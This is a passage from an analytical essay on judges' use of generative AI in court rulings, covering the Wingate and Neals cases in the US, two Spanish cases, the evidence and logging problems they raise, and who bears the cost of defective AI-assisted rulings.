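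The letter leaves three gaps. Wingate named the tool but not the version. Grassley had asked about both the original order and its replacement, but Wingate described the use of AI only for the original. He also didn't say whether he had read the original before it went out in his name. That question matters most to anyone who relies on the judge's signature, and only Wingate and his staff could answer it.

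The second gap mattered because the corrected order still cited a ruling that did not exist. *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use* (Stieber, 2026) and PJ Media both report this. Either the chambers' normal review missed an invented case, or the chambers skipped that review twice in four days. In August 2025, Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while a lawsuit continues, and incorporated the corrected order into it.

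### The appeal

The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. News From The States reports that the state also wanted a new judge, partly because of the AI-drafted order. Before the hearing on 31 August 2026, the appeal judges told the lawyers to be ready to discuss reassigning the case, "especially in light of the use of AI by the district court", according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*. *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* (Brewer, 2026) reports that one of the judges asked at the hearing whether they could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision.

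They never had to answer. On 22 October the three judges unanimously set aside the injunction and sent the case to a different judge. They found that Wingate had not done the analysis the Supreme Court requires when people challenge a whole law under the First Amendment. A judge must first establish what the law covers, then ask whether its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. Wingate had largely assumed that the plaintiffs' fears were justified. An appeal court could find this mistake whether he, his clerk or Perplexity had made it, and Judge Jerry Smith's opinion leaves open who did, attributing the misuse of the law to the district court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent".

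The reassignment depended partly on the facts the AI invented. According to quotations in the National Law Review (2026), the court considered three factors: whether Judge Wingate would find it hard to set aside his earlier views and mistaken findings, whether public esteem for the courts would suffer if he kept the case, and whether the benefits of a new judge outweighed the burden of repeating work. On the first factor, the court pointed to his unexplained removal of the invented facts and thought he might be tempted to prove that his first view had been right. The test depends on what could reasonably be expected of a judge in his position, so nobody had to prove what he had actually thought.

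That is a success for the first view, but it took 15 months, and the state had to give the appeal court a copy of the original order. In late October the plaintiffs still had several weeks to ask for a rehearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026).

The way Wingate's explanation came out also poses a problem for the first view. Mississippi, a party to the case, asked him for one in the summer of 2025 and got none. A senator asked in October and got one within about two weeks. Judges who oppose records fear that records would expose judicial work to political pressure. But here, with no ordinary procedure for the parties to use, a politician ended up questioning a judge about his drafts.

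### The intern in New Jersey

Judge Julien Neals's faulty opinion surfaced in much the same way. On 30 June 2025 he refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in CorMedix, a drug company. On 22 July the company's lawyers wrote to him. According to Grassley's parallel letter to Neals, they complained of quotations that the defendants denied making, quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions, and misstated outcomes of cases. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* notes that the lawyers did not mention AI. They did not need to identify the cause of the errors to challenge them.

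Neals withdrew the opinion and in late August issued a new one, again refusing to dismiss the suit. In a footnote, he wrote that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but did not explain why the draft was full of mistakes. In October, replying to Grassley's questions, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. This broke the law school's policy and a chambers ban on generative AI, which Neals had communicated only orally. He has since put the ban in writing.

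A ban makes a judge's position clear but gives the judge no way of knowing whether staff comply. As in Mississippi, an early draft had reached the docket without the usual review, and the letter doesn't say whether Neals had read it. Because the outcome didn't change, a CorMedix lawyer might also reasonably ask whether the judge reconsidered the motion or just fixed the citations to support a conclusion he already had. The same suspicion can arise when a judge corrects an opinion written without AI. The company could at least contest the new reasons, which is probably as much as the law can offer.

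### Spain: a fine for sending the file to ChatGPT

A civil panel in a Spanish provincial court discussed an appeal and assigned one of its judges to write the ruling. When he submitted the text for signature, the other judges found parts of his conversation with ChatGPT in it. They told the president of their court, who informed the General Council of the Judiciary.

El Español's *Primer expediente a un juez por hacer una sentencia con IA* (2026) describes the exchange with ChatGPT revealed by the leftover text. After ChatGPT mentioned that a court had refused some evidence, the judge asked "Qué prueba denegó" (what evidence did it refuse), and then where ChatGPT had got this from. He also asked for the result to be "un poco más extenso" (a little longer). The Council's disciplinary prosecutor, Ricardo Conde, concluded that the judge must have uploaded the whole case file, since ChatGPT knew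 about the refused evidence, and must have had ChatGPT write the ruling. The judge maintained that he had only used it to polish his own text.

Conde proposed a 15-day suspension for inexcusable ignorance of judicial duties, which is a very serious offence, and a fine for disclosing case information. El Español reported the proposed fine as 1,000 euros and El País as 501. The public prosecutors, a separate body, saw no offence and asked the Council to close the case.

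On 27 April 2026 the Council's disciplinary commission voted six to one to impose only a 1,000-euro fine. El Español's *El primer expediente a un juez por usar IA en una sentencia* (2026) reports that the majority did not consider it proven that ChatGPT had written the ruling, and gave weight to the panel having already settled the legal grounds and the outcome. According to El País' *El Poder Judicial sanciona a un juez por usar Chat GPT* (2026), the legal basis was a provision on judges who reveal, outside the proper channels, facts they learn in office. That headline is a little misleading, because a judge could have committed the same offence by emailing the file to a friend.

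The commission had better evidence on delegation than most investigators will have, because the other judges on the panel knew what they had decided before anyone opened ChatGPT. Richeri sat alone in Chubut, so there were no such witnesses in his case. The commission's evidence about the conversation was much weaker. A request for a longer version is consistent with either account. The remark about refused evidence isn't conclusive by itself, since ChatGPT might have invented it, and the judge's second question suggests he may have wondered about this. The complete conversation, with its list of attachments, would have settled both points.

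The result also gives judges an odd incentive. If the judge had used a tool supplied by the Council for the same drafting, he would have disclosed nothing to an outside company and, on the commission's findings, would have committed no offence. That is sensible as data protection, but it means the sanction is no evidence that Spain can enforce the duty to decide personally, which its Instruction 2/2026 puts first, though the commission may have been right that this judge had not breached that duty.

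### Citations that came from someone else

On 1 December 2025, a judge in the Spanish city of Ceuta issued an order that annulled earlier steps in a criminal case and blocked an appeal. The order relied on several Supreme Court rulings, each with a number, a date and quoted doctrine. Telecinco's *Un abogado denuncia a un juez de Ceuta por usar presuntamente IA* (2026) reports that the defence lawyer, Rachid Mohamed Hammu, searched the official database, found none of them and complained to the Council.

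According to Hammu, the false rulings first appeared in a report by the prosecutor, and the judge copied them without checking. Hammu infers from their form that AI invented them, which is plausible but unproven. COPE's *Un abogado usa inteligencia artificial para una resolución y desata un escándalo* reports that the Council is investigating the judge. The judge has published a rectification, which Hammu disputes, according to Menéame's *El abogado Rachid Mohamed Hammu pone en tela de juicio la rectificación*.

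In *Campos v. Munoz*, a California appeal court reprimanded a judge who had made a similar mistake with the parties' citations. American judges often sign orders drafted by one side's lawyers, so false citations can reach a ruling even if the judge has never used a chatbot.

In both cases the breach is a failure to check, which anyone can establish from the ruling and a legal database. A log of the judge's own AI use might have been empty, which could have misled an inspector into thinking that no machine-written text had reached the ruling.

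### The cases side by side

| Case | How the problem came to light | Evidence available | Consequence | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wingate, Mississippi | The state's lawyers noticed invented parties and quotations | Both orders and Wingate's letter | The appeal court vacated the injunction and moved the case to a new judge | Errors of law, and the test for reassigning a case |
| Neals, New Jersey | Defence lawyers noticed false quotations | The opinion and Neals's letter | Neals withdrew and replaced the opinion | None needed, since he corrected his own ruling |
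| Provincial court, Spain | Colleagues found chatbot text in the draft | The leftover text, and the panel's earlier deliberation | A fine of 1,000 euros | Disclosure of case information |
| Ceuta, Spain | The defence lawyer could not find the cited rulings | The order, the prosecutor's report and the official database | An investigation by the Council | A complaint that the judge had not verified the law he relied on |
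| *Campos v. Munoz*, California | An appeal | The order and the parties' citations | A reprimand from the appeal court | The judge's duty to check an order before signing it |
| Richeri, Chubut | The appeal judges noticed a chatbot line | The line | An annulment, which a higher court reversed | Inadequate reasons, then lack of proven harm |

No authority in the table disciplined a judge for delegating a decision to AI. The one completed sanction, in Spain, was for a breach of confidentiality. Wingate had a case reassigned to another judge, which is embarrassing, but he keeps his office and the rest of his cases.

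American courts have been readier to punish lawyers than judges. In a case about a lawyer's brief, the Fifth Circuit relied on its power to discipline members of its bar and on an inherent power to sanction abuse of the judicial process. It has no such direct power over a trial judge. The Judicial Conduct and Disability Act allows complaints about federal judges, but excludes those that directly concern the merits of a ruling. A complaint about an AI draft would therefore have to concern the judge's conduct, such as signing the draft without reading it, which is usually what outsiders have the least evidence of.

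### How cases come to light

Every case in the table surfaced through visible traces. In Spain and Chubut the trace was leftover chatbot text, and in the others it was something false that a reader could look up. The Georgia divorce decree also surfaced through fake case law, and the family court decision that the chamber in Azul annulled surfaced through false citations. A much smaller group of judges, including McNall, disclosed their AI use voluntarily, and their rulings did not come to notice because of mistakes.

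The known cases are a poor guide to what usually goes wrong, because some errors are easier to catch than others. Suppose AI leads to 100 rulings with an invented citation and 100 in which the judge overlooked evidence because a summary left it out. If lawyers catch 60 of the invented citations but only three of the omissions, about 95% of the 63 known cases involve invented citations, although these make up only half of the errors. A court that designed its safeguards around the known cases would buy citation-checking software and do nothing about the omissions.

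This doesn't show that there are many hidden cases, because the figures are invented and we would also see few cases if judges mostly used these tools well. The survey of American federal judges suggests that few of them use AI to draft, which limits how many rulings could contain invented citations or leftover chatbot lines. It limits omissions less, because using AI to summarise is more common. The known cases can't show how common hidden errors are, but an audit of randomly chosen rulings could.

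The sample also leaves out judges who were careful to remove signs of AI use. If the Spanish judge had deleted a few lines from his draft, his colleagues would probably have signed it, and the Council would never have learned about the upload.

Even an appeal court that suspects a judge used AI may be unable to tell, as the Fifth Circuit's uncertain remark about the Texas election case showed. If that judge had not used AI on the case, a record would have spared him the insinuation.

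### Didn't appeals fix these rulings without a log?

Supporters of the first view can fairly reply that lawyers and appeal judges caught the errors from the text alone. In Mississippi, the invented plaintiffs were removed within three days. In New Jersey, a single letter was enough. The Fifth Circuit saw that analysis was missing by reading the injunction. A log would have added little to that part of its judgment and might have slowed the case with an argument about prompts.

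This reply is convincing for the kinds of error in these cases. It also depends on who read the rulings. Mississippi's attorney general has a staff of lawyers, and CorMedix had a large law firm. Hammu searched the database because his client had lost an appeal over those citations. A tenant without a lawyer would have had a much harder time with the same rulings. In the Los Angeles study, defective judgments stood because the defendants had never answered the claim.

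A success rate calculated from known cases is also bound to look good, because it leaves out the errors nobody has found. To measure how well appeals work, we would need to know how many faulty rulings nobody appealed.

At the August hearing, the judge asked whether the invented material had influenced the result. An appeal court can often avoid that question by finding another legal mistake, as this one did. If Wingate's legal analysis had been sound and only the facts had been invented, the panel would have had to guess or order a new decision. If the prompts had been saved, it could at least have seen whether the clerk had asked for an order blocking the law or for a neutral summary of the arguments.

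However, the logs that Brazil and the EU envisage would probably not have supplied those prompts. Wingate's clerk used Perplexity, Neals's intern and the Spanish judge used ChatGPT, and Richeri never named his tool. In Ceuta and California, the false citations came from other people's documents. A court that logged only its own software would most likely have had no relevant logs in any of the six cases. Brazil's duty to report private tools might not have helped either, since an intern breaking a ban would have been unlikely to report using one.

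The best-known failures therefore support logging less than people who cite them tend to assume. They support it indirectly, if judges and clerks would use a good official tool instead of public chatbots. They more directly support a simpler duty to save the conversation, wherever it took place, as soon as a party questions a ruling. Chat histories normally stay in the user's account until somebody deletes them. On 22 July 2025, when the state filed its motion, Wingate's clerk could probably have printed the whole conversation.

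### Who pays when a ruling causes loss

A wrong ruling about money usually takes from one party what it gives to the other. If the wholesaler in the café case appeals and wins, the café owner has to pay the first invoice after all, which reverses most of the loss. The appeal still costs money and takes time, and in other cases the ruling does harm that money can't repair, such as months in prison.

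Judges almost never pay for defective orders, and American judges are immune from claims for damages over their judicial acts. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) the Supreme Court upheld this immunity even for a judge who had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing. A party wrongly bound by a federal injunction may be able to recover losses from a security that the other side had to deposit, but that money comes from a litigant who may not have known how the order was drafted. In the Mississippi case both sides have paid for 15 months of litigation over a defective order, and the teachers now have to start again before a new judge. The Fifth Circuit treated the wasted work as a cost "already on the balance sheet".

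Article 121 of Spain's constitution entitles people to compensation from the state for damage caused by judicial error or the abnormal functioning of the justice system. Injured parties can't sue the judge, but the state can recover the money from a judge who acted with intent or gross negligence. Annulling a ruling does not by itself create a right to compensation, and anyone claiming for judicial error must first get a court to declare that the error occurred.

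Hammu's complaint seems to have been written with this in mind, since he describes the Ceuta order as the result of "un funcionamiento anómalo" (anomalous functioning). It is still unclear whether a judge's unchecked AI text counts as judicial error, abnormal functioning or neither. *Uso indebido de la IA en resoluciones judiciales y actos procesales*, an El Derecho forum of Spanish jurists, is about the lack of a clear procedural framework for AI.

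A claim against the tool's supplier is less promising. The losing party has no contract with the supplier. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers software and applies from 9 December 2026, provides compensation for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for a lost lawsuit. A court could claim under its own contract with the supplier, but it would need evidence that the tool, rather than the judge's instruction, had caused the error.

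Records matter more for compensation than they did for correcting the rulings in the table. To recover money from a judge, a state has to show intent or gross negligence, and the times in a log could help it do that. The same log could clear a judge who checked every citation in the database and found a real case that the tool had misdescribed. If a tool applied a repealed time limit in 200 small debt rulings and 190 of the losing parties never appealed, the court would also need records to find those 190 before anyone could pay them.
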